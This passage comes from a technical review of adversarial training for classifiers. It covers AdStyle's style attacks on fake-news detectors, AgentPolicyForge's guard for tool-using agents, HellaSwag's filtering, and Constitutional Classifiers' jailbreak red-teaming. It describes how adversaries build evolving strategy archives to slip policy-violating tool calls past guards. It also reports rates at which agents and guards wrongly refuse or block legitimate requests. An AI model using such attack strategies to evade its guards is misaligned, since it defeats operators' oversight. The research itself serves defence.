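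| **Instruction A** | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Instruction B** | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| **Instruction C** | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

There are nine pairs of one fake and one real article. Under B, the judge rates the fake higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/9. An adversary that maximised the fooling rate would choose C, which fools the judge about every article. AdStyle treats C as no better than A, which never fools the judge.

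Park and colleagues avoid C because instructions that reverse the verdicts often change the content as well as the style. Suppose a fake article claims that police arrested a senator, and GPT-3.5, told to write cautiously, turns it into a report that police deny the rumour. The judge would correctly pass the rewrite, but the rewrite would still carry the original article's "fake" label. The AUC would fall, and the next epoch would train the judge to flag accurate reporting.

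Using 0.5 as the dividing line makes some sense because each instruction applies to real and fake articles alike. An instruction can remove a stylistic difference between them, which leaves the judge at chance, but it has no obvious way to swap their styles.

An attacker who knows the labels can swap the styles of real and fake news, though. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three language models on SheepDog's test articles, in which real news reads like a tabloid and fake news like a respectable paper. Without any fine-tuning, the models classified about 75% of the original PolitiFact articles correctly. Under the strongest attack, they classified between 32% and 37% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The rewriting was meant to preserve the facts, so a reversed verdict does not prove that the content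 changed. A reversed verdict is better evidence of changed content in AdStyle's search, where every article gets the same instruction.

Even there, the rule may discard useful attacks. The most valuable instruction to train on would be one that reversed the verdicts but kept the meaning, and the coherency check is meant to identify such instructions. If Park and colleagues fully trusted that check, they would not also need to penalise reversals.

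The score can also miss wrongful flags, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose a sensational tone raised all six ratings above 0.5 without changing their order. The judge would flag every real article, but the AUC would still be 1 and the search would find nothing to exploit. This may not be rare, since Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's sensational and emotional rewrites make all articles read like fakes. Park and colleagues also report their results as AUC, so those results would not reveal such flags either.

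Scores from 30 articles are noisy too. If half are fake, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1, so an instruction that reduced the judge to chance would still score worse than 0.1 about a third of the time. Using the same articles for every candidate in a round makes the comparison fairer, but the search can still favour instructions that happen to suit those articles. Yang and colleagues saw this in their searches, where accuracy was often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the examples used for scoring than on the test.

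### Do the labels survive rewriting?

The labels are only reliable if GPT-3.5 keeps the facts, and even mild rewriting doesn't always do that. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract an article's central claim and check whether its objective-style rewrite supported the claim, then repeated the check in the other direction. The claim was supported for 86–89% of articles. The checker may have been wrong about some of the rest, but several percent of the rewrites a judge trains on could easily have wrong labels.

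Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten for each sentiment. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, and most of the failures were altered quotations. With only ten articles per group, the true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 100% for neutral rewrites and from 40% to 89% for negative ones. When a small language model did the same check, its agreement with the expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so an automatic check is useful but misses some changes.

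AdStyle's instructions are a harder test than any of these. In one example, GPT-3.5 rewrites a report that Senator John McCain is meeting advisers and donors in Aspen. A "chaotic" version calls them "rich donors", and an "absurdly humorous" one sets the scene in a "mystical town". Neither change matters much for a news item about a meeting. An instruction to write an "absurdly exaggerated" account of a real event is a bigger problem, because the result is no longer quite accurate but keeps the label "real" in the training data. Rewrites inherit their labels on the assumption that they change style and not content, and that assumption starts to fail here.

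The coherency check only partly protects against changes in meaning. GPT-3.5 does both the rewriting and the checking, so it may miss the same changes both times. The program also rescales the check's result to run from 0.1 to 1, so an instruction that changes every article's meaning is less likely to be chosen but still can be.

### Results under attack

To test the judge, Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles in the styles of CNN, the New York Times, the Sun and the National Enquirer. The table gives the average AUC over these four attacks, for judges trained on all the training articles and for judges trained on a tenth of them. Constraint is a collection of social media posts about COVID-19.

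| Dataset and share of training data | Plain training | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, all | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| PolitiFact, 10% | 0.611 | 0.653 | 0.783 |
| GossipCop, all | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| GossipCop, 10% | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| Constraint, all | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| Constraint, 10% | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.922 |

AdStyle scores highest in every comparison, and its lead over SheepDog is largest when data are scarce. It achieved this without losing accuracy on ordinary articles, with an AUC of 0.946 on unaltered PolitiFact articles, compared with 0.936 for plain training.

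But PolitiFact's test set has only about 155 articles. At that size, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUC of 0.94 and 0.03 for one of 0.90. If the errors were independent, AdStyle's lead of 0.085 over plain training would be about 2.3 standard errors, and its lead of 0.039 over SheepDog only about 1.2. The real comparison is somewhat more precise, because the judges were tested on the same articles. Averaging over four attacks adds little precision, since all four restyle those same articles; Singh and colleagues count only the original articles for this reason. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Wu and colleagues averaged ten runs of their judge, while Park and colleagues give one figure per setting with no error bars.

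The GossipCop results with a tenth of the training data are better evidence. The test set has nearly 1,600 articles, and the gap of 0.063 between AdStyle and SheepDog is almost four standard errors. With all of the training data, the gap shrinks to 0.005, which could easily be chance. So the search seems to help most when the judge is trained on few articles.

Even a real lead over SheepDog would not show that searching for prompts works better than using fixed ones. In Park and colleagues' released code, AdStyle starts from a judge already trained with SheepDog, then trains it for ten more epochs with thousands of extra rewrites. The comparison lacks a control in which a SheepDog judge is also trained for ten more epochs, on new rewrites in the same four tones.

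Park and colleagues assigned articles to the training and test sets at random, so articles about the same story could appear in both. This may also inflate the score of every detector in the table. Wu and colleagues instead tested on the most recent fifth of PolitiFact and GossipCop, which is closer to how a detector would be used.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so the judge might have learned GPT-3.5's writing style. To test this, Park and colleagues repeated the PolitiFact attacks with Google's Gemini-Pro as the rewriter. AdStyle scored 0.912, SheepDog 0.890 and plain training 0.831. AdStyle's lead over plain training barely changed, which suggests that most of the robustness was not specific to GPT-3.5. But its lead over SheepDog fell from 0.039 to 0.022, so part of the search's benefit may have been specific to GPT-3.5. AdStyle also led, with 0.921 to SheepDog's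 0.900, when the attacks came from a paraphrasing model whose weights had been trained to fool a detector.

All of these attacks restyle the text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FACTGUARD* that it is still uncertain how much generated styles help against unfamiliar style attacks. They have a language model extract an article's topic and events before the judge assesses it. Tahmasebi and colleagues similarly rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both in training and in use. These approaches try to remove style from the input, so nobody has to anticipate which styles an attacker will use. They need a language model for every article they check (though He and colleagues train a smaller version that doesn't), whereas AdStyle needs one only during training.

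### The score history and the selection rule

Park and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AdStyle one at a time and repeated the PolitiFact attacks. These are the averages:

| Version | AUC under attack |
|---|---|
| Full AdStyle | 0.940 |
| No coherency in the selection | 0.931 |
| Three candidates chosen at random | 0.930 |
| No adversarialness in the selection | 0.927 |
| Scores shown only as high, medium or low | 0.926 |
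| Selection by adversarialness alone | 0.925 |
| No score history | 0.883 |
| Plain training | 0.855 |

The selection rule makes little measurable difference. Choosing at random, which discards all three criteria, lowers the score by 0.010, while dropping only coherency lowers it by 0.009 and dropping only adversarialness lowers it by 0.013. If each criterion contributed something, dropping all three should lower the score most. One would expect these results if the rule hardly mattered and the full version had a slightly lucky run. Differences of 0.01 are also too small to measure reliably with 155 articles. Park and colleagues do report that random selection made training slower and less stable, which would be a reason to keep the rule.

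Removing the score history lowers the average AUC by 0.057, more than four times as much as dropping any one criterion. With 155 articles, even this difference is only suggestive, but the AUC fell under all four attacks, by 0.098 for CNN's style and by about 0.04 to 0.05 for the others. Without the history, the average is below SheepDog's 0.901. If that version also started from a SheepDog judge, ten rounds of unguided rewriting either did not help or did slight harm.

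Removing the history takes away both the earlier instructions and their scores, so the resulting loss doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 learned from the scores what confuses the judge. Without the history, GPT-3.5 receives much the same prompt every round and has no record of the tones it has already tried. It may therefore keep proposing similar ones, and the loss could come from this reduced variety. Showing GPT-3.5 the earlier instructions in random order without scores would separate the two explanations.

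Yang and colleagues ran a similar control in their own setting. They hid the scores but kept the instructions sorted from worst to best, and the search did worse than with the scores visible. This makes it more likely that scores help AdStyle too, although Yang and colleagues had a fixed target and could measure it with less noise. Replacing exact scores with three levels lowered AdStyle's performance by only 0.014, which is still consistent with scores helping. Each score had an error of 0.1, so the exact numbers held little more information than the levels did.

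### Increasingly odd instructions

The instructions quickly became strange. Those selected in the first round specified a "sarcastic and mocking tone" and a "chaotic and disorganized tone". In the next round, GPT-3.5 wrote instructions for a "haunting and macabre tone" with a sense of "impending horror and madness", and for an apocalyptic tone with elements of surrealism.

The prompt encourages GPT-3.5 to pile on adjectives, because each proposal must differ from everything on the list and adding adjectives is an easy way to do that. The instructions varied less than their vocabulary suggests, since nearly all of them still asked for the article "in a … tone". Park and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format of the four starting prompts. An instruction to turn the article into an interview, or to move the false claim down to the ninth paragraph, would have differed more from the existing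 instructions than another variation on a horrified tone.

Hardly anyone spreading false news would disguise it as a horror story, but Park and colleagues argue that such rewrites help the judge against imitations of CNN because unfamiliar sentence structures make it robust to style in general. They point to perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Under the model on which they built the judge, AdStyle's rewrites had an average perplexity of 9.05, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens, compared with 4.26 for SheepDog's. The explanation is plausible, since training on sober, sarcastic and apocalyptic versions of an article with the same label makes tone less useful for predicting that label. But AdStyle's rewrites also used a narrower vocabulary than SheepDog's, so they were not more varied in every respect.

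Perplexity rose from round to round and then levelled off. Park and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the rewrites were getting harder for the judge, but perplexity doesn't measure that directly, because a text can be bizarre and still easy to classify. Perplexity may have levelled off because GPT-3.5 had reached the strangest prose it would write while keeping to the story, or because the longer instructions had stopped changing its output. Neither would mean that the judge was stable, in the sense that retraining it on new rewrites would leave it unchanged. A cross-play matrix, which tests each round's instructions against every round's judge, would be more informative. If the tenth round's instructions confused the first round's judge more than the first round's own instructions did, the search would have found stronger attacks.

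## AgentPolicyForge: a guard for tool-using agents and an archive of attack strategies

In AgentPolicyForge, the adversary draws on a written archive of attack strategies. Shang and colleagues trained one judge while the archive grew and another while it stayed fixed. This is a cleaner comparison than the one Park and colleagues made by removing AdStyle's score history, which also removed the adversary's record of what it had already tried. O'Neill and colleagues did not compare their loop with one in which the adversary's prompt stayed the same.

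### What the judge decides

AgentPolicyForge calls its judge a guard. The guard supervises an agent, which is a language model that can call tools, such as a function that transfers money or edits a customer's record. Companies have policies that restrict how agents may use these tools. Putting the policy in Claude Sonnet 5's prompt reduced the share of attack episodes in which it carried out forbidden calls from more than 98% to 14.8%. With the policy, the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests.

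The judge examines each call before it runs. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the text of the policy, a description of the tool and whatever is visible of the system's current state. A call breaks the policy if any of these holds:

- the tool is not on the permitted list;
- a condition that applies to the call is not met, given its arguments and the current state;
- the call touches a resource outside the permitted set.

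A forbidden tool is easy to spot, so every violation in the test set uses a permitted tool. If the policy caps transfers at $500 and the agent proposes to send $650, the judge has to compare the amount with the cap, because the tool's name doesn't show the violation. The policies cover ten kinds of rule, including amount limits, prohibited hours and a ban on accessing other people's records.

The judge outputs a level from 0 to 4. Only level 4, "block", stops the call. Level 2, "verify", flags the call as suspicious but lets it run in the main evaluation.

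Ordinary code could enforce many of these rules. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a framework that compiles policy documents into checks that run before each action. Shang and colleagues want a judge for policies that nobody has turned into code.

### One round

The adversary is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Shang and colleagues state that its weights stay frozen. The judge is Qwen3-14B, an open model, and its training lasts ten rounds.

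1. The program picks 100 planned violations and 100 planned compliant actions. For each violation, the adversary retrieves strategies from the archive and writes four versions of a request. Each compliant action supplies one request, which goes in unchanged, for a total of 500.
2. The agent receives each request without the policy and proposes a call. The current judge gives its verdict.
3. The program runs every valid call in an isolated copy of the software, even if the judge would have blocked it.
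4. It discards calls that fail, calls that do not match the request, and cases that its rule-checking code, the *verifier*, cannot decide.
5. Claude Sonnet 5, now acting as labeller, reads the policy, the call and the record of what happened, and writes the answer the judge should have given.
6. The program mixes the new cases with saved ones and draws equal numbers of violations and compliant calls. It aims for 320 cases a round, but filtering left between 130 and 170.
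7. The judge trains for ten small steps on batches of 32, so it sees each case about twice.
8. The system drafts new strategies from the attacks that worked and those that failed, tests them, and adds the ones that pass to the archive after merging duplicates.

The label applies to the call the agent proposes. If the plan was a $650 transfer but the adversary's request mentions only $500, and the agent proposes to send $500, the case counts as compliant.

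### The archive as a prompt update

Each strategy is a short note on how an attack works, when to use it and which assumptions to avoid. O'Neill and colleagues' adversary worked from requests that the judge had already trained on, whereas a strategy can produce requests that the judge has not seen. Retrieval also keeps the adversary's prompt short, because the program adds only the relevant strategies. An earlier system, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), also kept an archive, but it stored adversarial prompts in a grid arranged by their features.

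Written notes can deteriorate as a model revises them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns that concise summaries tend to drop useful detail. AgentPolicyForge mostly avoids repeated revision by adding new notes and merging only those with the same meaning.

AgentPolicyForge also tests each candidate strategy by generating attacks with and without it on scenarios set aside for training. The candidate must come up in at least two scenarios, must not reduce the number of confirmed violations, and must not rely on invented facts or authority. It can then qualify as either a "production" or an "exploration" strategy. A production strategy must get at least one attack that failed under the old archive past the judge, and must gain more such cases than it loses. An exploration strategy must produce at least one successful attack without lowering the total.

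This is a low bar because the adversary's text varies between attempts, so a second attempt with the old archive might have found the same gap. Even so, only seven strategies passed in ten rounds, which took the archive from 18 to 25. Four of the seven were production strategies, and together they accounted for six new successes.

Validation matters because a frozen model tends to copy whatever its notes contain. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that retrieve their own past work as examples. On questions about medical records, an agent with a fixed memory of 100 examples answered 16.9% correctly. An agent that stored everything it did answered 13.0% correctly, because it repeated its old mistakes and then stored the results. Storing only correct answers raised accuracy to 38.9%. When a language model decided what to keep, the agent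 beat the fixed memory on the medical questions (31.4%) but fell below it on a driving task (37.0% against 40.5%). AgentPolicyForge has an advantage here because code confirms that a violation took place.

### Two checks on the labels

Running the calls shows what they did, but a $650 transfer can succeed and still break the rule, so the result also has to be checked against the policy. AgentPolicyForge checks it twice, once with the verifier and once with Sonnet 5, and the two can make different kinds of mistakes.

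The verifier applies a rule exactly as its programmer encoded it, so it errs where the code doesn't capture what the policy means. The "dual approval" rule, for example, requires an approval for large amounts, but the code checks only that the approval field isn't empty. It would accept a call in which the agent filled in the field itself. The verifier can also return no verdict, in which case the program drops the case and the judge isn't trained on it. Shang and colleagues justify training a judge by pointing to policies that lack code, but they train and test it on cases that code can decide. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how it would handle a rule such as "expenses must be reasonable".

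Sonnet 5 can interpret a rule more flexibly but can also misread it. It wrote the training answers, proposed the calls and drafted the test labels, so a consistent misreading could affect all three. A person checked the test labels, and a later blind review agreed with 98 of 100. Nobody has measured the accuracy of the training labels.

Shang and colleagues report that Sonnet 5 agreed with the verifier on 94% of the 3,036 released records for which the verifier reached a verdict. When the two disagreed, Sonnet 5 was usually more lenient. It passed 180 of the 1,095 calls that the verifier marked as violations, and flagged 11 of the 1,941 that the verifier marked as compliant.

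The judge trained on Sonnet 5's labels was stricter than the one trained on the verifier's labels, even though Sonnet 5's labels were more lenient. After ten rounds, it let through 8.2% of attacks in familiar kinds of scenario, compared with 11.4% for the other judge. It also blocked slightly more harmless episodes, 7.5% compared with 6.5%. Each judge trained on data from its own run, so the labels may not explain the difference.

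The environments can also introduce errors. They come from *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write 1,000 small applications, each with its own database and tools. Two other models inspected 100 of them. One reported bugs in 74% and the other in 83%, though many of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. If a bug makes a call fail, AgentPolicyForge loses a training case. A tool that fails to check its input is a worse problem, because it can run a call that real software would reject.

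Wang and colleagues compared ways of checking whether an agent had completed its task, and used each as a training reward. On one test of tool use, their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5 when a language model judged success from the agent's actions alone, 60.0 when code judged it from the database, and 65.9 when a language model judged it with access to the code's findings. The result supports giving the labeller a record of what the tool call did, although completing a task is different from obeying a policy.

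### Saved examples and balanced classes

The saved examples keep old attacks in the training data so that the judge does not forget them. Balancing the two classes discourages indiscriminate blocking, which matters because each round starts with 400 requests that aim at a violation and only 100 that do not. The program also reserves 15–20% of the compliant half for calls that the judge has just blocked by mistake, if there are enough of them. It also limits the share of each class that can come from any one kind of rule.

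Shang and colleagues do not test removing the saved examples, the balancing or the validation of strategies one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. Even with balancing, training raised the share of harmless episodes that the judge blocked in familiar kinds of scenario from 3.6% to 7.5%.

The unchanged compliant requests may be partly responsible. If only the violating requests show signs of the archive's strategies, the judge can learn to treat those signs as evidence of a violation. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a similar system. It trains a judge of chatbot requests against an adversary with fixed weights and a growing pool of written strategies, and it disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The judge passed 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It passed 59% when trained without the disguised harmless examples,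 and 25% when trained without any harmless examples. AgentPolicyForge's judge should depend less on wording, because it also sees the call itself.

### Keeping the archive fixed

The two runs started with the same judge and the same 18 strategies, and they used the same schedule of planned actions, the same labeller, and the same budget for generation and training. In both, the adversary wrote new requests every round and the judge trained on its recent mistakes. Only one run could add strategies to the archive, so the comparison measures the effect of updating the archive in a loop that already selects training data based on the judge's mistakes.

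The main test has 1,070 episodes from kinds of scenario seen in training, half of them attacks. Another 304 episodes come from groups of scenarios absent from training, although they use the same ten kinds of rule. An attack succeeds if at least one violating call runs before the judge blocks anything. A harmless episode counts as wrongly blocked if the judge stops at least one call in it.

| Judge | Levels that stop a call | Attack success, familiar | Wrongful blocks, familiar | Attack success, new groups | Wrongful blocks, new groups |
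|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 only | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Fixed archive | 4 only | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Growing archive | 4 only | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Untrained | 2 and above | 3.2% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 18.4% |
| Fixed archive | 2 and above | 2.8% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 17.1% |
| Growing archive | 2 and above | 3.0% | 12.5% | 2.6% | 17.8% |

Most of the improvement in the first three rows, under the main rule, came without archive updates. Training cut attack success by 11.4 points in familiar scenarios, with 2.6 of those points coming from the updates, and by 9.2 points in the new groups, with 1.3 coming from the updates.

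The updates had few rounds in which to have a larger effect. The first new strategy entered the archive at the end of round four, so both adversaries used the same strategies for the first four rounds. The last two additions could affect only rounds nine and ten.

The difference in familiar scenarios is still too large to be explained by the choice of test episodes. The judge from the growing-archive run missed 44 of 535 attacks, and the other judge missed 58. The first judge caught 15 attacks that the other missed, and missed one that the other caught. The 95% interval for the difference, after allowing for similarities between episodes from the same scenario, runs from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. In the new groups, the judges missed 12 and 14 of 152 attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

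But these intervals compare two particular judges, and Shang and colleagues trained each only once. The generated requests vary at random, so two runs with identical archives would also produce somewhat different judges. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether a gap of 14 attacks is unusual.

The pattern of corrections is another reason for caution. The four production strategies concerned prohibited hours and access to other people's records, but those two kinds of rule account for only five of the 14 fewer misses. Another eight involved protected identifiers, such as account numbers reserved for the system. The new strategies may have helped indirectly, or the second run may have produced better examples of the protected-identifier rule. Shang and colleagues say they cannot link the corrections to particular strategies.

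### Flagging and blocking

In 13 of the 15 corrected cases, the fixed-archive judge had already flagged the violation at level 2, and the growing-archive judge flagged it at level 4. If operators block everything the judge flags, as in the last three rows of the table, the growing archive's advantage disappears. In familiar scenarios, the fixed-archive judge misses 15 attacks and the growing-archive judge misses 16.

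The same is true of much of the benefit of training. The untrained judge misses only 17 attacks under this rule. It already flagged 96.7% of violating calls, and ten rounds of training raised that to 96.8%. Training mainly changed how firmly the judge responded. The training answers contain only levels 0 and 4, so fine-tuning teaches the judge to block the calls that it used to mark for verification.

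The judge became somewhat better at telling the two classes apart, since wrongful blocks under the stricter rule fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. Still, an operator who could send flagged calls to a person for approval might gain little from the training and nothing from the archive updates. The firmer verdicts are useful to an operator who needs an automatic decision. The trained judge let through fewer attacks than an agent with the policy in its prompt (8.2% against 14.8%) and stopped slightly fewer harmless requests. It also missed far fewer attacks than PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised judge from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which missed 32.5% but wrongly blocked only 2.8% of harmless requests.

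The evidence outside these environments is thin. On VIOLA, a set of recorded sessions of several agents working together, the growing-archive judge missed 18 of 96 violations and the fixed-archive judge missed 23. The growing-archive judge caught eight violations that the fixed-archive judge missed, and missed three that it caught. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Both judges wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 harmless sessions.

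### Evidence from two related systems

All these tests replay recorded calls, so neither judge faces an adversary that has adapted to it. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does include a test against an adaptive adversary. Its judges look for hidden instructions in web pages, and its frozen adversary keeps notes on its earlier attempts. For the smaller of the two judges, three cycles of training against this adversary reduced the share of cases in which the adversary succeeded within ten attempts from 28.8% to 5.6%. But this result compares the judge before and after those cycles, so the gain combines the effect of the adversary's notes with that of extra training on fresh attacks. The fixed-archive control separates these two effects.

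Qi and colleagues provide the closest parallel to that control. With equal amounts of training data, their full system caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine benchmarks. A judge trained against a fixed pool of 200 strategies caught 92.5%, and one trained against a pool that grew without using the current judge's responses caught 91.7%. A growing pool was therefore better than a large fixed one only when the judge's verdicts guided its growth.

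The gap was wider for types of attack that Qi and colleagues left out of training. Those attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the judge from the full system, 38% against the judge whose adversary did not use its verdicts, and 49% against a judge trained on a fixed pool of 50.

They also tested adversaries from different stages against the same judges, which O'Neill and colleagues had tried with less clear results. Adversaries with later pools were more successful against earlier judges, and one with 150 strategies got 84% of its attacks past the judge from the 50-strategy stage. An adversary can therefore become stronger without any change to its weights. But some of that strength came from strategies collected from outside sources, whereas AgentPolicyForge's adversary learns only from its own record of attacks.

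## HellaSwag and Constitutional Classifiers: generators that receive no feedback

Most of the improvement in AgentPolicyForge's judge came in a run whose archive never changed. Two well-known projects give some idea of how much a judge can improve when the generator receives no information about its verdicts. In HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, a program takes text that a generator has already written and keeps whatever a classifier gets wrong. In Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic described in 2025 for dangerous requests to its chatbot, the generator works from a list of topics, and no program picks out the examples that the judge gets wrong.

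### Choosing endings that deceive a classifier

HellaSwag builds on an earlier test, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). Each SWAG question gives a short description from a video caption and four possible endings. One ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Wrong answers written by people or machines contain patterns of wording that a classifier can pick up without understanding the question, so SWAG used a procedure called adversarial filtering to remove the most obvious ones.

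Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, repeated the procedure with stronger models:

1. GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, writes a large pool of endings for each context. It has had a little fine-tuning on similar text, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. The program assigns several generated endings to each context and splits the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
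3. A fresh copy of BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, trains on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, the program replaces the generated endings that BERT spots easily with others from the pool.
5. The program draws a new random split and repeats the process until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

BERT restarts from its original weights each round and serves only as a tool for building the set of questions, which is the final product. GPT gets no feedback about which endings fooled BERT, but the questions still get harder because the program keeps changing which endings it uses.

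How well this kind of selection works depends on the pool of candidates. SWAG's endings came from an older, weaker language model. When Zellers and colleagues filtered that model's endings with BERT-Large, BERT-Large's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30%. The weaker model's style was apparently present in nearly everything it wrote, so selecting among its endings could not hide it. The same limit should apply to an adversary that adapts through its prompt, to the extent that prompt updates only select from attacks the model can already produce.

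Filtering also collects labelling errors, because some generated endings that get past the classifier are good answers. After filtering, people chose the official answer to only 60% of the questions based on video captions. Crowd workers then rated the endings. The researchers replaced generated endings that looked realistic and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT-Large's accuracy also rose, from 25.5% to just over 50% in the finished dataset, which suggests some of its earlier "mistakes" were reasonable answers.

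The other source of questions, how-to articles from WikiHow, needed less repair. People scored 93.5% on these before any human checking, probably because the endings were three times as long and gave GPT more chances to write something absurd. But longer endings also helped the classifier. BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for endings of one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three, so Zellers and colleagues compromised on two.

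### Scores at release and since

The finished test had 70,000 questions. People answered 95.6% of them correctly, and the best model, BERT-Large, answered 47.3%. An older model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time and estimated that reaching human accuracy without better algorithms would take a billion GPU-hours.

Models caught up much sooner. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested several open models on HellaSwag. Their figures imply that Qwen 2.5 32B answered about 92% of the questions correctly, and about 70% when it saw only the four endings. Across the models, removing the context or replacing it with Latin filler text left about 68% of the answers unchanged.

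The wrong endings seem easy to recognize. One recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Chizhov and colleagues had a language model annotate the 10,042 questions in the validation set, and checked a sample of its annotations against human ones. The model found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings of 69% of the questions, but in only 24% of the right endings. In 85% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible.

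BERT had beaten SWAG in much the same way. It scored 86.7% on the full questions, 74.8% on the endings alone, and 60.4% on the endings alone with their words shuffled. HellaSwag's adversarial filtering removed many of the clues that BERT-Large could use in 2019, but evidently left others that stronger models could find later.

### Hard for every model, or only for the filter?

HellaSwag was difficult for every model that Zellers and colleagues tried, including those not used for filtering. This is limited evidence that the difficulty carries over between models, because BERT-Large, which did the filtering, was the strongest model they tested, and the others would be expected to do worse anyway. In a better test, they filtered the questions with a smaller version of BERT. BERT-Large then scored 63% on the how-to questions, compared with about 41% when it had done the filtering itself, so only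 some of the difficulty carried over to the larger model.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with 18 models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their filter removes easy questions without replacing them. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, then drops the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

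Stronger filters generally left harder questions for all the models. In MNLI, one of the datasets, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%.

Filtering usually lowered the scores of the model it used more than those of other models. Apart from the weakest models, which were already near the bottom of the ranking, nearly every model dropped several places on questions filtered with its own representations, and none rose. Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in questions that people had written to defeat a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on two rounds of questions written against it, while most other models scored near chance. So the difficulty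 is partly general and partly specific to the targeted model, and that model's scores overstate how hard the questions are for others.

Some of the shared difficulty may come from doubtful labels. When Phang and colleagues used stronger filters, a larger share of the remaining questions were ones human annotators had disagreed on. Doubtful labels are a nuisance in a benchmark, but in a training loop wrong labels would also train the judge to make errors, as mislabelled rewrites can in AdStyle.

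### Examples written from a list

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop Anthropic's chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. The chemistry version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals.

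A language model writes requests for each category on the list, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Ordinary chatbots would refuse much of this work, as ToxiLab's models did, so Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones. A second, prompted model discards the few refusals that remain. The program then varies the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks.

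Each example takes its label from the category the generator was writing for, so no one labels the examples individually. Every later variation of an example keeps its label, much as AdStyle's rewrites keep the label of the original article. The training data also include harmless text that the generator did not write, some of it from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on these data, one for users' requests and one for the chatbot's replies. The second has to work while the reply is still appearing, so that the system can cut it off. But the label describes the complete reply, and a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. The judge therefore estimates after every token whether the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, with the loss

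$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{CE}}(y, p_t)$$

Here *y* is the label, *T* is the number of tokens, *p_t* is the estimate after *t* tokens and *L*_CE is the cross-entropy. *L*_next is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which discourages the model from forgetting its earlier training, and *λ* sets its weight. At first *p_t* is the judge's score at token *t*, but during training it gradually becomes the highest score up to that token. This matches how the system works in practice, where it cannot take back a decision to stop.

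Including the harmless categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the judge trained without them also saw a fixed pool of harmless text. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking threshold by limiting false alarms, so a judge that recognises harmless requests can use a stricter threshold and catch more attacks.

The first version of the system also trained on attacks a model wrote from descriptions of known techniques. Sharma and colleagues left these out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy. Labels taken from the generator's instructions are least reliable for examples near the boundary, which are potentially the most instructive.

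### Red teaming, refusals and cost

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompting method that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got Claude to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none got it to answer more than five with the same detail as an unguarded model.

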